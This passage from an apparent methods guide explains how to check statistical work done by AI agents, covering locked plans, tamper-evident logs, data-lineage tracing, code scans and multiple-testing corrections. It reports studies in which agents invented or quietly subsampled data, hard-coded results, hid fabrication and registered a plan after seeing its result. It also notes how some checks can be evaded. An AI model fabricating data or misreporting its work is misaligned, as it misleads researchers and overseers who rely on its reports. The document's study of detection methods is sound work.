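Another option is to let the agent develop its analysis on one part of the data, freeze the code and have someone else run it on the rest. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (Novák, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents this way with simulated collider data. Each agent had up to seven and a half hours to build an analysis on a public dataset. The team then froze the code and ran it offline on 10 to 40 sealed datasets per task, each with different hidden true values. Code tuned too closely to the public dataset does badly on the sealed ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 60% of the score of the expert reference analyses, GPT-6 Astra 38% and Claude Opus 5.5 31%.

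Changing the true values also catches an agent that relies on memory. The mass of the Higgs boson is about 125 GeV, but in one of these simulated worlds it might be 115, so the remembered answer is wrong. Ordinary held-out data don't catch this, because the published answer is right for them too. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem, that its model might have seen the trials' outcomes during training. A later lock can't remove that knowledge, so a well-known public dataset is a poor choice for a confirmatory test by an agent.

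### A trial run with a known answer

Unlike real data, synthetic data have a known true effect, so the planner can check the script's conclusions against it. For the invented trial, the planner could generate many datasets in which the treatment lowers the score by 1.25 points, and many in which it does nothing. The locked script should report "lowers symptoms" in about 80% of the first group and some effect in about 5% of the second. The agent can repair the script any number of times at this stage, because the synthetic scores contain no information about the real ones.

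*Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (July 2026) describes a system that automates such a trial. The system generates one dataset in which the assumptions of the analysis hold and up to three in which it deliberately breaks one. The script has to recover the known effect and detect the broken assumptions. If the script fails, another agent repairs it, for up to 12 rounds.

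The team compared the system with a single script from Claude Opus 4.6 on 33 real studies, using an explicit and a vague version of each question. The system never reported an effect in the opposite direction from the reference, while the script did so once in 66 attempts, a difference that could easily be chance. The system failed to give a confidence interval in 24 cases, compared with 12 for the script. Some of these failures were crashes, but in others the system had flagged a reason to doubt any causal answer. Its estimates were closer to the reference than the script's for the explicit questions and further away for the vague ones. The system cost $12 to $13 per run, compared with about $0.15 for the script.

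These results do not show that a trial run makes the final numbers more accurate. They are also a poor test of the idea, because after 12 rounds the system used its last script even if that script had never passed. A stricter rule would release the real data only to a script that has passed.

A script can also pass the trial but fail on real data, because synthetic data contain only the problems their designer thought of. A designer who did not know about the "no answer" code in the immigration data, for instance, would have left it out. Shuffled real data would include the code, so it is worth running the trial on both.

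### Software that refuses to run

Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, set up the experiment's software so that it would not run any part of the experiment unless the protocol was identical, character for character, to the latest version committed to the repository. In the experiment, one language model wrote tests for a program, and a second model tried to catch the planted bugs that those tests had missed. The aim was to find out whether the second model did better if it came from a different company than the first.

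This prevents unrecorded changes, but anyone who commits an amended protocol can still run it. Otterson made ten numbered amendments and one change to the prompt template, and logged the reason for each.

The lock did not prevent a false result. The first analysis found that a model from a different company did far better (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶), but the software had a limit on reply length and was cutting off the wordier model without warning. Every automatic check had passed, and only a reviewer who went through the completed analysis found the error. After Otterson corrected the limit and repeated the affected runs, the difference was no longer significant. A lock does not correct a faulty measurement, which is another reason to do a trial run before locking the plan.

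### Who writes the log

A log of every attempt lets a reader see how many analyses the agent ran before the one it reported. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a system for controlling what agents may do, describes a common way to protect such a log. Each entry contains a number, the previous entry's hash and its own hash, which the software computes from the number, the previous hash and the entry's contents. If someone edits entry 5, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 6.

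Someone could delete the last few entries undetected, because the hashes in the shorter chain would still match. Someone with full access could also rewrite every entry and recompute all the hashes. Both changes become detectable if the software regularly copies the latest hash to a place that neither the agent nor its operator can alter.

A tamper-evident log cannot show events that were never written to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes such a log for agents, explicitly does not guarantee that the log is complete. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, similarly criticize ordinary experiment logs for showing only what the researcher chose to share. In their system, a separate program monitors each run and an independent service signs the record, so the researcher never holds the signing key. The service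 also counts failed and interrupted runs, but the system cannot detect runs made outside the monitoring program.

An analyst can close much of that gap by controlling access to the data. If the agent can read the real outcomes only inside an environment that logs every command, it cannot analyse them without leaving a record. The environment should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. An agent's own notes are weak evidence that it left nothing out, but they are still useful. The log in Moreno and colleagues' system, for instance, records failed approaches so that later agents do not repeat them.

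The log should include crashes and repeats as well as successes. Otterson spent more money on runs that proved invalid than on the ones that counted, which a reader could not have guessed from the final results. One part of the experiment failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, Otterson wrote down that another failure would count as missing data, and followed that rule. Without such a rule, a researcher who starts by rerunning crashed attempts can end up rerunning until the result looks right.

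### A plan registered after its result

Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, reports an analysis that was registered after its result was known. The paper measures how well AI auditors find faults in other models' work. A Claude agent designed, ran, analysed and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and pre-registered nearly all of them. But it registered one analysis a day after computing the result and committing it to the repository, in a document that wrongly stated that the registration came first. The analysis tested whether the bugs that auditors missed were ones that the program's specification had left open. An earlier amendment had specified the main method, but three parts of the analysis were new. Dong has withdrawn the document and now describes the analysis as unregistered.

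A hash and an outside time stamp on the plan would not have exposed this, because both would have been genuine even though the plan was written late. The commit history shows the true order because the result was committed before the plan, so results need time stamps as well as plans. The agent could compute the result first because the ratings it needed were already available. Software like Otterson's could have withheld the ratings until the plan was locked.

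The same project had two smaller lapses. The agent committed one amendment together with the test items it was supposed to govern, and committed another after two pilot readings that the amendment covered. Dong discloses all of this, but the repository is not yet public, so readers cannot check the order of events.

### Pre-registering for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a different way to stop researchers from steering the result. It concerns language models used as research instruments, for example to label thousands of texts before a statistical test, rather than agents that do the analysis. A researcher can reword the labelling prompt until the labels give the desired answer. Under the proposal, the researcher settles the prompt on current models, registers it with a rule for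 which future models are eligible, and runs the study on the first eligible model released after that. The researcher cannot tune the prompt to that model because it does not yet exist when the prompt is registered.

The team tested this with 11 prompts and settings on two tasks in which the supposed effect was absent. Models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. When a setting produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The team also registered its own experiment in March 2026. Seven settings had produced a false effect on the last model before registration, and six of them did not produce one on the first eligible model afterwards. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

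The diary figure probably overstates the benefit. The team counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs, although the true rate was about 50. A model guessing at random would reach 53 about 31% of the time, so many of these effects may have been noise that would have disappeared on any repeat.

The proposal does little for an agent that analyses an existing dataset, because the next model will use the same data, and the person who writes the plan may already know which specification gives the result they want. The proposal is useful if the agent's analysis depends on labels from a language model, because the next model's labels do not exist when the plan is locked.

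## Detecting fabricated, substituted or subsampled data

An agent can run the tests in a locked plan exactly as written and still reach a wrong conclusion because it analysed the wrong data. Fabricated data are values that nobody measured. Substituted data are real but come from a source other than the one in the plan. Subsampled data are part of the right dataset, presented as all of it. In each case the test can run without an error and return an ordinary p-value, so someone has to check the data separately from the statistics.

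### What agents have done with the data they were given

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out machine-learning projects and write them up. They gave each system 35,000 labelled sequences of coloured shapes, with code for loading them, and asked for a classifier. They had secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a classifier that had learned the true rule could score only about 80% or 70%. Each system ran 20 times.

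Agent Laboratory used only a subset of the supplied data in one run and generated its own dataset in another, noting in the log that this would allow faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 subsampled or replaced the data in five runs, and its papers did not always disclose this. It reported perfect accuracy in three of those runs and 97.5% in a fourth, both higher than any classifier could legitimately achieve on the supplied labels.

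An implausibly good result is therefore worth investigating, but it is not a reliable warning sign. Agent Laboratory's run on invented data, for example, scored 66%, below its ceiling of 70%. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so seven departures in 40 runs is a poor estimate of how often current agents do this.

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers by writing the simulations from scratch. No agent fully reproduced any of them. In several tasks, the agent wrote plausible simulation code that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the required output files using a simplified formula, hard-coded values or a fitted curve instead of finding the cause. In one task, the agent built most of a simulation of interacting quantum particles, but its plotting scripts did not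 use the simulation and drew exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants. The data behind several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogue 28 incidents from four agent systems that their group built for earth science. When a download failed, some agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate-model output. In another run, an agent reached an archive that required payment, could not pay, and invented the data instead. In one session, an agent selected ten climate models for a regional study, three of them for their high resolution. In a later session, an agent replaced those three with standard-resolution versions but still presented the results as coming from "the ten selected models". The team chose the incidents to illustrate what can go wrong and warns against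 using them to estimate how often such failures happen.

### How an obstacle leads to invented data

If a download fails, the rest of the script lacks a variable it needs, and an agent can get the script to run by adding one line that generates random numbers. Similarly, an agent can make a slow job finish within the time limit by using a tenth of the data or a simple formula. Qiu and colleagues' tasks had limits of between 13 minutes and six hours, and the agents often wrote programs that used too much memory or converged too slowly.

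A required format can lead an agent to fabricate data even when nothing has crashed. In an example from *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, a user asked for a table comparing several drugs. The agent noted that it needed sourced data to avoid making things up, but when it couldn't find some of the data, it filled those cells with invented values anyway. A check for blank cells would not catch this.

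Yang, Liu and Xu (2026), in *SciIntegrity-Bench*, tested how much fabrication comes from explicit pressure to finish. They gave seven models three tasks whose data files were empty or badly insufficient. They ran each model on each task three times with instructions not to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and three times without them. Agents completed the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with those instructions and 35 of 63 without them. They concealed the fabrication in 13 runs with the instructions and two without. The models nearly always made the same choice when a task was repeated, so the evidence is closer to 21 independent cases than 63. It still suggests that removing the pressure makes agents more honest about inventing data but doesn't make them do it less.

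Newer results are more encouraging. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Haiku and OpenAI's Codex on one of the same empty files, and neither agent fabricated anything. Haiku also avoided misconduct in all 18 other scenarios it completed. These were single runs, so they don't show how reliably an agent will decline to invent data.

Many false results arise because the agent didn't notice that its data were incomplete. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools that four agents were using, in 2,100 runs. When the tool refused permission, the agents usually reported the problem, and they asserted a wrong or unsupported answer in only 15% of runs. When the tool returned a truncated or degraded result that looked normal, they did so in 38% of runs. In one example, an agent received only half of the rows and reported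 their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues count this as fabrication, although the agent had correctly added up real numbers.

None of these studies measured intent directly. The best evidence is what agents write while they work, and it suggests expedience more often than a plan to deceive. In a case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent doing a meta-analysis could not read a source table because it was an image. Its code comments openly described "reconstructing" the group means from an assumed baseline. The agent then pooled these numbers with others and reported effect sizes, confidence intervals and a p-value of 0.047. The paper describes such cases as rare. The final result would mislead readers whatever the agent's motive, so a checker doesn't need to determine the motive.

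The cause matters for prevention. Kaynar and colleagues added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. With the instruction, the rate of wrong answers fell from 15% to 6% in cases where the tool refused permission, but went from 38% to 40% in cases where the data were truncated. An agent can't report missing data it doesn't know about. The instruction is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but truncated data require a check that does not depend on the agent.

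### Hashes and delivery records

Comparing the file's hash with the one in the contract takes a fraction of a second and shows whether the file has been replaced or altered. The software that runs the agent should compute the hash from the file that the script opens, because an agent that does the check itself can hash the correct file and then analyse another one.

A matching hash doesn't show that the agent used the whole file, or used it at all. The script might open the file, fail to parse it and continue with invented values. Re-saving a spreadsheet can cause a false alarm, because the hash can change even when the data haven't. If a change is legitimate, someone should record the new hash before the analysis.

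When an agent downloads data during the run, there may be no hash to check the data against. Kuznetsov and colleagues recommend a delivery manifest, a machine-readable record of what the agent requested, what it received and what was missing. One of their tools stored downloaded files under labels that left out the months. When an agent asked for all twelve months, the tool returned an earlier file covering only June to August and reported success. A manifest listing the months in the delivered file would have exposed the gap.

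If the download tool fails, it should also stop the run. *CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the group's climate systems, in which a failed archive search gives the agent an unambiguous error and prevents it from continuing with made-up dataset details.

### Row counts and identifiers

The next check is to count the rows after loading, after each cleaning step and at the test itself, and compare each count with an expected number, which has to come from outside the run. In one of the *SciIntegrity-Bench* tasks, Claude received a file of sensor readings with nine column headings and no rows. It reported loading 2,400 rows and produced a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. A program that counted the rows in the original file would have caught this.

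Kaynar and colleagues' experiment shows why detecting missing data requires an outside figure. They built a monitor that checked whether the numbers in an answer appeared in the tool's output or followed from the rows the agent had retrieved. Across all faults, the full monitor reduced wrong answers from 17% to 11%. When the data were truncated, it reduced them only from 38% to 32%, and a version that used code alone did not reduce them at all. A total computed from half the rows agrees with those rows, so only someone who knows how many rows there should be can detect the problem.

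Counts can also match by coincidence or design, so the checker should compare the set of participant identifiers at each step with the set in the raw file. This reveals duplicated or replaced participants. To detect invented outcomes attached to real identifiers, the checker also has to compare each participant's outcome with the raw file, which is quick for a dataset of ordinary size. Pantiukhin and colleagues' system prints the minimum, mean, maximum and dimensions of the data after every piece of code. These summaries help a reviewer notice strange changes, but they wouldn't expose well-made synthetic data.

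Most false alarms here come from legitimate processing. Splitting each patient's follow-up into time periods adds rows, and many regression commands silently drop anyone with a missing covariate. A contract that gives the expected count at each step, not just after loading, avoids most of these alarms.

### Scanning the code

Invented results usually come from random-number generators or values typed into the code, and a scan can look for both. *VeriLoop*'s scanner analyses the structure of each Python script without running it. It flags random or mock data in code that handles errors or missing files, lists of constants assigned to a performance measure, and printed text that already contains a result. Pantiukhin and colleagues' scanner relies on variable names, and raises its most serious warning when a script assigns random numbers to a variable named after a climate model.

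Each rule has an obvious gap. *VeriLoop*'s rule for random data does not apply to the main part of the script, so an agent could generate random data there. A rule based on the names of climate models would miss random data stored under a neutral name such as `x`. Neither rule for random numbers would flag the invented data in Qiu and colleagues' quantum example, because they came from a smooth formula. An agent can also create a false data file in one script and load it in another that looks normal, so the scan has to cover every script and command in the run.

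*VeriLoop* reports no false alarms from its code scan in 18 sound runs that were not used to develop the rules. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 15%. The scan caught planted examples of mock data and a hard-coded result, but the team had already seen those examples when it finalized the rules. None of the 18 runs contained a fault, so the share of new faults the scan would catch is unknown. *VeriLoop* also cites FabScore, an audit of 144 AI-written papers, in which 44.6% of fabricated experiments relied on hard-coded or simulated components, so even a perfect scan for such components would have missed more than half of the fabricated experiments.

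A broader rule that flags every random-number generator would catch more, but it would also flag more legitimate statistics. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing rows at random from the real data, permutation tests shuffle labels, and multiple imputation draws replacements for missing values at random. It is better to list the permitted uses in the contract, including the number of rows in each draw, and flag everything else. A rule that allowed random numbers that only choose rows, but forbade those that become data values, would reject multiple imputation and let an agent analyse a random half of the participants. The planned analysis of the invented trial needs no random numbers, so the scan can stop that run if it finds any.

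Literal values are also hard to judge, because scripts legitimately contain significance thresholds, unit conversions and published figures for comparison. A number is more suspicious if the script writes it to the results file without computing anything from the data.

### Tracing results to the raw file

Someone checking an analysis can trace a number in the results file back through the script that wrote it, the files that script read, and the scripts that created those files, to the raw data. The record of this path is called data lineage. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) discusses it and points out that ordinary experiment trackers rely on the assumption that an agent used the data it claims to have used. Software that logs every file opened and written can reconstruct most of the path automatically. In the quantum example, tracing the figures back would have ended at a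 plotting script that never read any simulation output.

Tracing takes longer than a scan because a person often has to interpret the path. It can also raise false alarms if the record is incomplete. *VeriLoop* includes a program that looks for the source of each reported decimal. The program raised two false alarms among 289 numbers, one of them because it had searched only the output folder and missed a value that the agent had quoted correctly from the raw data.

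A script can also open the right file and never use what it reads. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a perturbation test for this, in which the checker changes one item of data and reruns the analysis. If the result should change but doesn't, the analysis did not use that item.

The invented trial makes this easy because the result is a difference between two means. The checker can add one point to every treatment-arm score in a copy of the data. The reported difference should rise by exactly one point, and if it stays the same, the agent's numbers came from somewhere else. An agent that used a random half of the participants would pass this test, so the checker should also add ten points to the score of one participant in the treatment arm. If the arm has 1,000 people, its mean should rise by 0.01. If the agent used only 500 of them, the mean will rise by 0.02 if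 that participant was included and stay the same otherwise.

Some sound analyses give almost the same result after a small change to the data. For example, a median may not move when one extreme score becomes more extreme. The checker should therefore work out how the change should affect the planned test before treating an unchanged result as evidence of fabrication.

### A clean rerun

The check that takes the most computation is to rerun the frozen script on a new machine that contains only the raw data and the required software. This doubles the computing time, which is trivial for a t-test but considerable for a six-hour simulation. The rerun excludes files left over from earlier attempts, values that remained in memory and anything the agent edited by hand. It also shows, without relying on a model's opinion, whether the code produces a reported number. Dong used reruns to establish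 the correct answers when testing AI auditors on reported results.

A matching rerun does not rule out fabrication, because a script that generates fake scores from a fixed random seed will produce the same result every time. A useful variation is to delete the raw file and run the script again with no internet access. The script should stop with an error. If it still produces a p-value, it computed that value without the raw file.

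An honest analysis can give slightly different results when rerun because of different software versions, parallel processing or random seeds. A bootstrap standard error based on 1,000 resamples varies by about 2% between seeds. The contract should either fix the seed or state how large a difference is acceptable.

### A missing half of the trial

Suppose that the agent in the invented trial analyses only 500 people per arm and does not say so. The standard deviation of the scores is still about 10, so the standard error of the difference becomes

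√(10²/500 + 10²/500) ≈ 0.63 points

instead of 0.45. The degrees of freedom, which for this test depend on the size and spread of the two groups, fall from about 1,998 to about 998. The contract requires the agent to report both numbers, so a reader can detect the cut without access to the data or the code.

The degrees of freedom distinguish an analysis of the full trial from one run on half the data. In Welch's test, they always lie between the size of the smaller group minus one and the total number of people minus two, with the exact value depending on how similar the two standard deviations are. That range is 999 to 1,998 with 1,000 people per arm, and 499 to 998 with 500 per arm. The ranges don't overlap, so a correct analysis of the full trial could not report 998. A program should check for the range rather than for exactly 1,998, because standard deviations of 9.5 and 10.5 would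 give about 1,978 in a correct run.

For smaller cuts the ranges overlap, so the standard error is more useful. If the arms are equal in size, the number of people in each is the sum of the two squared standard deviations divided by the squared standard error. With 600 people per arm and standard deviations of 10, the standard error would be about 0.58, and the formula would give (100 + 100)/0.58², or roughly 600. If the agent reported "n = 1,000 per arm" with that standard error, the two figures would be inconsistent.

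If the agent chose one random half of the data without looking at the results, its p-value would still be valid, but the chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points would fall from 80% to about 51%. If it drew ten random halves and reported the most favourable result, the false-positive rate would rise from 5% to about 29%. The final report would look the same in both cases, so the log has to include every draw.

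An agent can also lose or invent data in ways that leave the summary statistics looking normal.

| Data in the test | Rows | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Cheapest check that detects the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 participants | 2,000 | 0.45 | 1,998 | No problem to detect |
| 500 per arm | 1,000 | 0.63 | 998 | Row count, or the reported statistics |
| 500 per arm, each entered twice | 2,000 | 0.45 | 1,998 | Unique identifiers |
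| Real identifiers with invented scores | 2,000 | 0.45 | 1,998 | Each person's score against the raw file |

The duplicated rows could come from a faulty merge of two files rather than an attempt to hide the cut, but they do more damage than the cut alone. The test counts 1,000 people as 2,000, so it uses a standard error of 0.45 when the true one is 0.63. If there were no real effect, the test would still report a significant difference about 17% of the time.

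## Detecting switched tests and undisclosed extra analyses

An agent that loads all 2,000 rows of the right file can still run a different test from the one in its plan. It can also run a dozen tests and report only the one with the best result. A checker can find a switched test by comparing the executed code with the plan. Extra analyses are harder to find, because each one can look reasonable alone and the abandoned ones may leave no trace in the results file.

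### Reading the analysis from the code

A program can parse a Python or R script without running it and list every call to a known statistical function. The checker then compares those calls with the contract.

| What to extract | Where it appears in the code | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Function name and options | `alternative="less"` makes a t-test one-sided |
| Formula | Variables passed to the model | `arm * age` instead of `arm + age` |
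| Filter | Commands that select rows before the test | Dropping everyone with a blank in any column, even an unused one |
| Standard errors | An option in the fitting command, or a separate later command | Treating two eyes of one patient as independent |

The change in the formula row is a single character. With `arm + age`, the coefficient for the arm is the treatment effect adjusted for age. With `arm * age`, the effect can vary with age, and the same coefficient becomes the effect at age zero, which is not of interest.

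When a script leaves out an option, the software uses its default. For example, SciPy runs Student's t-test by default instead of Welch's. The extractor therefore also has to account for the defaults of the installed version.

Parsing a script can miss formulas that the script builds while it runs, for example in a loop that tries each covariate in turn. It can also pick up tests that never run. Recording the calls as they happen is more reliable. The software that runs the agent can put a wrapper around each statistical function to record the options, the number of rows and the result before returning the result. The agent must not be able to edit the wrapper. Even then, the wrapper won't record a t-test that the agent computes by hand in three lines of arithmetic.

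Some differences between plan and code are harmless, such as a new file path. Waks and Glocker point out that these edits are made in the same configuration files as changes to the science, and that a setting's name doesn't show which kind of change is being made. Batch size, the number of examples a machine-learning program processes at once, sounds purely technical but can change what the model learns. The contract has to state which settings the agent may change freely.

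They also describe a failure they call binding drift, in which a person approves one plan, a later edit causes the software to execute another, and the report still carries the hash of the approved plan. To prevent this, the record should link the approved plan to the code generated from it, and that code to its outputs. Hashes can show that nobody altered any link, but not that the code does what the plan describes.

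### One changed argument

Suppose the treatment arm's mean in the invented trial is 0.80 points lower than the control arm's, with a standard error of 0.447, so t = −0.80/0.447 ≈ −1.79. The planned two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.074, and the contract's decision rule returns "no difference shown". If the agent adds `alternative="less"` to the command, p falls to 0.037 and the same rule returns "lowers symptoms".

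The one-sided and two-sided tests give the same difference, standard error, t and degrees of freedom, so checking only those numbers would not reveal a switch. The confidence interval does change, from −1.68 to 0.08 in the two-sided test, which includes zero, to minus infinity to −0.06 in the one-sided test. An agent that reports p = 0.037 next to the two-sided interval has reported results from two different tests.

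If the treatment does nothing, the planned test wrongly returns "lowers symptoms" in 2.5% of trials. An agent that switches to the one-sided test whenever doing so produces that result will report it in 5% of trials.

Changing a different argument, so that the agent runs Student's test instead of Welch's, would have almost no effect. The two tests give the same t when the arms are of equal size, and with 1,000 people per arm their p-values agree to at least four decimal places. The checker should still record that the agent departed from its contract, but the switch doesn't mislead the reader.

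### A second program written from the plan

A stronger check is to have someone write a second program from the contract alone, without seeing the agent's script or results, and run it on the same data. This program only has to carry out the planned analysis correctly once, whereas checking by reading the agent's code requires recognizing every way of writing a test, including hand-written ones. If the agent used a one-sided test, dropped 40 people or made an arithmetic mistake, the two sets of numbers will differ, however the agent wrote its code.

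A mismatch may mean that the agent switched tests, that either program contains a bug, or that the contract is ambiguous. Reading the code is the quickest way to find the cause, so the two checks work well together. Reading the code also catches changes, such as the switch to Student's test, that barely affect the numbers in this dataset but might matter in the next one.

This works only if the contract is precise. A second program written from a published methods section, like the one Alizadeh's agents received, would produce different results from almost any first program, whether or not the first was written honestly.

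Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used this check on their own results. They studied what happens when someone edits an agent's record of its past actions and another model takes over the task. Before the main experiments, the team froze a contract for each analysis that set the unit, estimand, interval and random seed. In one experiment, with 1,040 runs, the registered script could not be used because it required a verification step, which needed a file that the data-collection software could not write. The team wrote two new versions of the analysis from the contract, without that step, and the second did not import the first. The two agreed on all 16 differences between conditions and all 12 averages.

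In a follow-up experiment, two programs agreed on all 50 comparisons but, as the paper acknowledges, two programs can agree perfectly on an analysis that somebody chose after seeing the data. The team had collected only 4,068 of 4,320 planned runs, the registered program rejected incomplete data, and the team chose which runs to include after collection had stopped. A separate calculation is better evidence that this choice was harmless. It applied the registered rules to the complete blocks of runs and gave an effect of 4.627 percentage points, compared with 4.628 for the chosen set.

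Two programs can agree even if the data they share are wrong. Pakhomov and colleagues therefore replayed the recorded code of all 1,040 runs in the first experiment, and each run had the same outcome, success or failure, as before.

A second program can also repeat the first one's mistake, especially if the same model writes both, as Claude's repeated inequality error in the eye-disease study suggests. A person or another company's model is a better choice to write the second program, although Zhang's team saw models from two companies produce the same wrong estimate.

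### Justified and opportunistic switches

An agent may switch tests because the planned test can't run, because its assumptions fail, or because it gave a nonsignificant result, such as p = 0.074. The first thing to examine when working out the reason is the order of events in the log. If the agent recorded a problem with the planned test before computing its result, the result can't have prompted the switch. A concern about skewed scores deserves much less credit if the agent first raised it after seeing the p-value.

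The reason also has to justify the specific change. Skewed scores could be a reason to consider a rank test, but no feature of the scores can justify a one-sided test, because the direction of interest depends on the question and the planner settled that in advance. Pakhomov's team had a suitable reason, since the registered program would not run on their data. They also disclosed the change and calculated how much difference it made.

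Some switches are harder to classify because they are opportunistic but have a sound statistical reason. For example, an agent might check a test's assumptions only after getting a nonsignificant result. The assumptions may really fail, and the new test may even be better, but the agent would not have checked them if the planned test had given a significant result. The opposing agents in Miao's immigration experiment did something similar, criticizing only the results that went against their assigned beliefs. Gelman and Loken's argument applies here too, since the false-positive rate depends on what the agent would have done with other data.

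With an agent, unlike a human analyst, a checker can find out by experiment whether the result influences the choice of test. In the invented trial, the data manager could shuffle the scores and add a constant to one arm to make some datasets in which the planned test is significant and others in which it narrowly misses significance. Fresh copies of the agent then analyse both kinds. If they abandon the planned test in 14 of 20 near misses but only 2 of 20 significant results, the result is influencing their choice. This is a cruder version of the replays that Gunsilius and colleagues use to correct p-values. It takes little computation for a t-test, but could take a lot for an analysis that runs for hours.

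### The arithmetic of extra tests

If an agent runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level and every null hypothesis is true, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042. It keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But it reduces the chance of finding a real effect. In the invented trial, a difference would have to exceed about 1.28 points instead of 0.88 to count as significant, and the chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points would fall from 80% to about 47%.

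Correcting for multiple tests requires an accurate count of the tests run. Alizadeh's team found that Claude Code executed more than twice as many models as it had planned, so the number in the plan can be far too low. CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system, therefore uses the largest of the declared, logged and observed numbers of tests. If these are 1, 12 and 5 respectively, it corrects for 12 tests and requires p ≤ 0.0042, even if the agent has deleted the old tests from its final script.

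Taking the largest number works if the largest set of tests includes all the smaller ones. If the 12 tests in the history and the five in the final script were all different, the true total would be 17 and the threshold should be 0.0029. A list that identifies each distinct test would avoid this problem.

When CONFIRM lets a model revise a failed plan, it counts the new hypotheses cumulatively, and Wei and colleagues use the final total to set the significance threshold for every revision. A revision with p = 0.006 would pass after six tests (threshold 0.0083) but fail if the search ended at 13 (threshold 0.0038). Without this recheck, an agent could keep an early success no matter how many more tests it ran.

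The hardest practical question is what to count as an analysis. An agent can print the average score in each arm for men, women, older people and younger people, notice the largest gap, and test only that one. The wrapper around the statistical functions would record one test, although the agent has compared the arms in four groups. For a confirmatory analysis, it is therefore safer to log every command that reads the outcome together with the arm, and to treat any that the contract doesn't list as an extra analysis.

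### When the correction is too strict

The Bonferroni correction counts every test as a separate chance of error, so it is too strict for closely related specifications, which tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the agent runs Welch's test and the Mann–Whitney test on the invented trial and reports the smaller p-value. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-positive rate is only about 6%, because the two tests nearly always agree. A threshold of about 0.04 would bring the rate back to 5%, but the Bonferroni threshold is 0.025. With 50 variants of one regression, the overcorrection can be much larger.

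In a randomized trial, a checker can measure the overlap among the agent's analyses by shuffling the arm labels 1,000 times, running every analysis on each shuffle and recording the smallest p-value each time. The agent's smallest real p-value is significant at the 5% level if no more than about 50 of the shuffles produce a p-value at least as small. This correction for multiple analyses is milder when the analyses are more alike. The method requires working code for every analysis the agent tried, so the abandoned scripts are worth keeping.

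The correction is also too strict if the agent reports the locked test regardless of what the others found. That test's false-positive rate is still 5%, even if the agent ran 50 more, because the agent didn't choose it for its result. The extra analyses are then robustness checks, and penalizing them would discourage a good habit. The checker still has to confirm that the reported test is the locked one, and the report must not present a favourable robustness check as the planned result.

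CONFIRM partly handles robustness checks this way. Its 24 alternative analyses of a single brain measure don't add to the number of tests, and any that crash still count toward the 24. Even if four never finish, 15 must succeed to reach the required 60%, so an agent can't improve its score by letting inconvenient analyses crash. This overlap between safeguards may be why removing the correction for the number of tests from CONFIRM's strictest standard changed none of its benchmark scores.

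### When the log is incomplete

CONFIRM withholds a claim and labels it with the reason if nobody can document how the agent searched, or if the agent used the full dataset to choose its hypothesis. Treating a missing log as zero tests could loosen the threshold. If the log with 12 tests disappeared and the checker counted it as zero, the largest remaining count would be five and the threshold would rise from 0.0042 to 0.01, so a result with p = 0.008 would pass.

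That may be too severe when only a small part of the log is missing. A checker can divide 0.05 by the p-value to find how many tests the result can withstand under a Bonferroni correction. A result with p = 0.001 stays significant for up to 50 tests, and one with p = 0.02 for only two. If the log has a five-minute gap and each model takes a minute to fit, the result with p = 0.001 is probably safe. In the invented trial, the same gap would be too long to trust the result, because an agent could run thousands of t-tests in that time.

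### Sequential error control

Counting tests is difficult when an agent designs each experiment based on the last one, because nobody knows in advance how many there will be. POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang's team introduced in 2025, controls the error rate without needing a fixed number of tests. Its agents take a broad hypothesis, such as that a gene influences a disease, work out what else should be true if it holds, test those implications one at a time and combine the evidence.

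The combination uses e-values. An e-value is a number, never negative, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One way to get an e-value from a valid p-value is

e = 1/(2√p).

A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, a p-value of 0.25 becomes 1, and a p-value of 0.64 becomes about 0.63. The system multiplies the e-values as they arrive and can declare support once the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error rate of 5%. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes all of it on each round of a fair game. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how the gambler decides when to stop.

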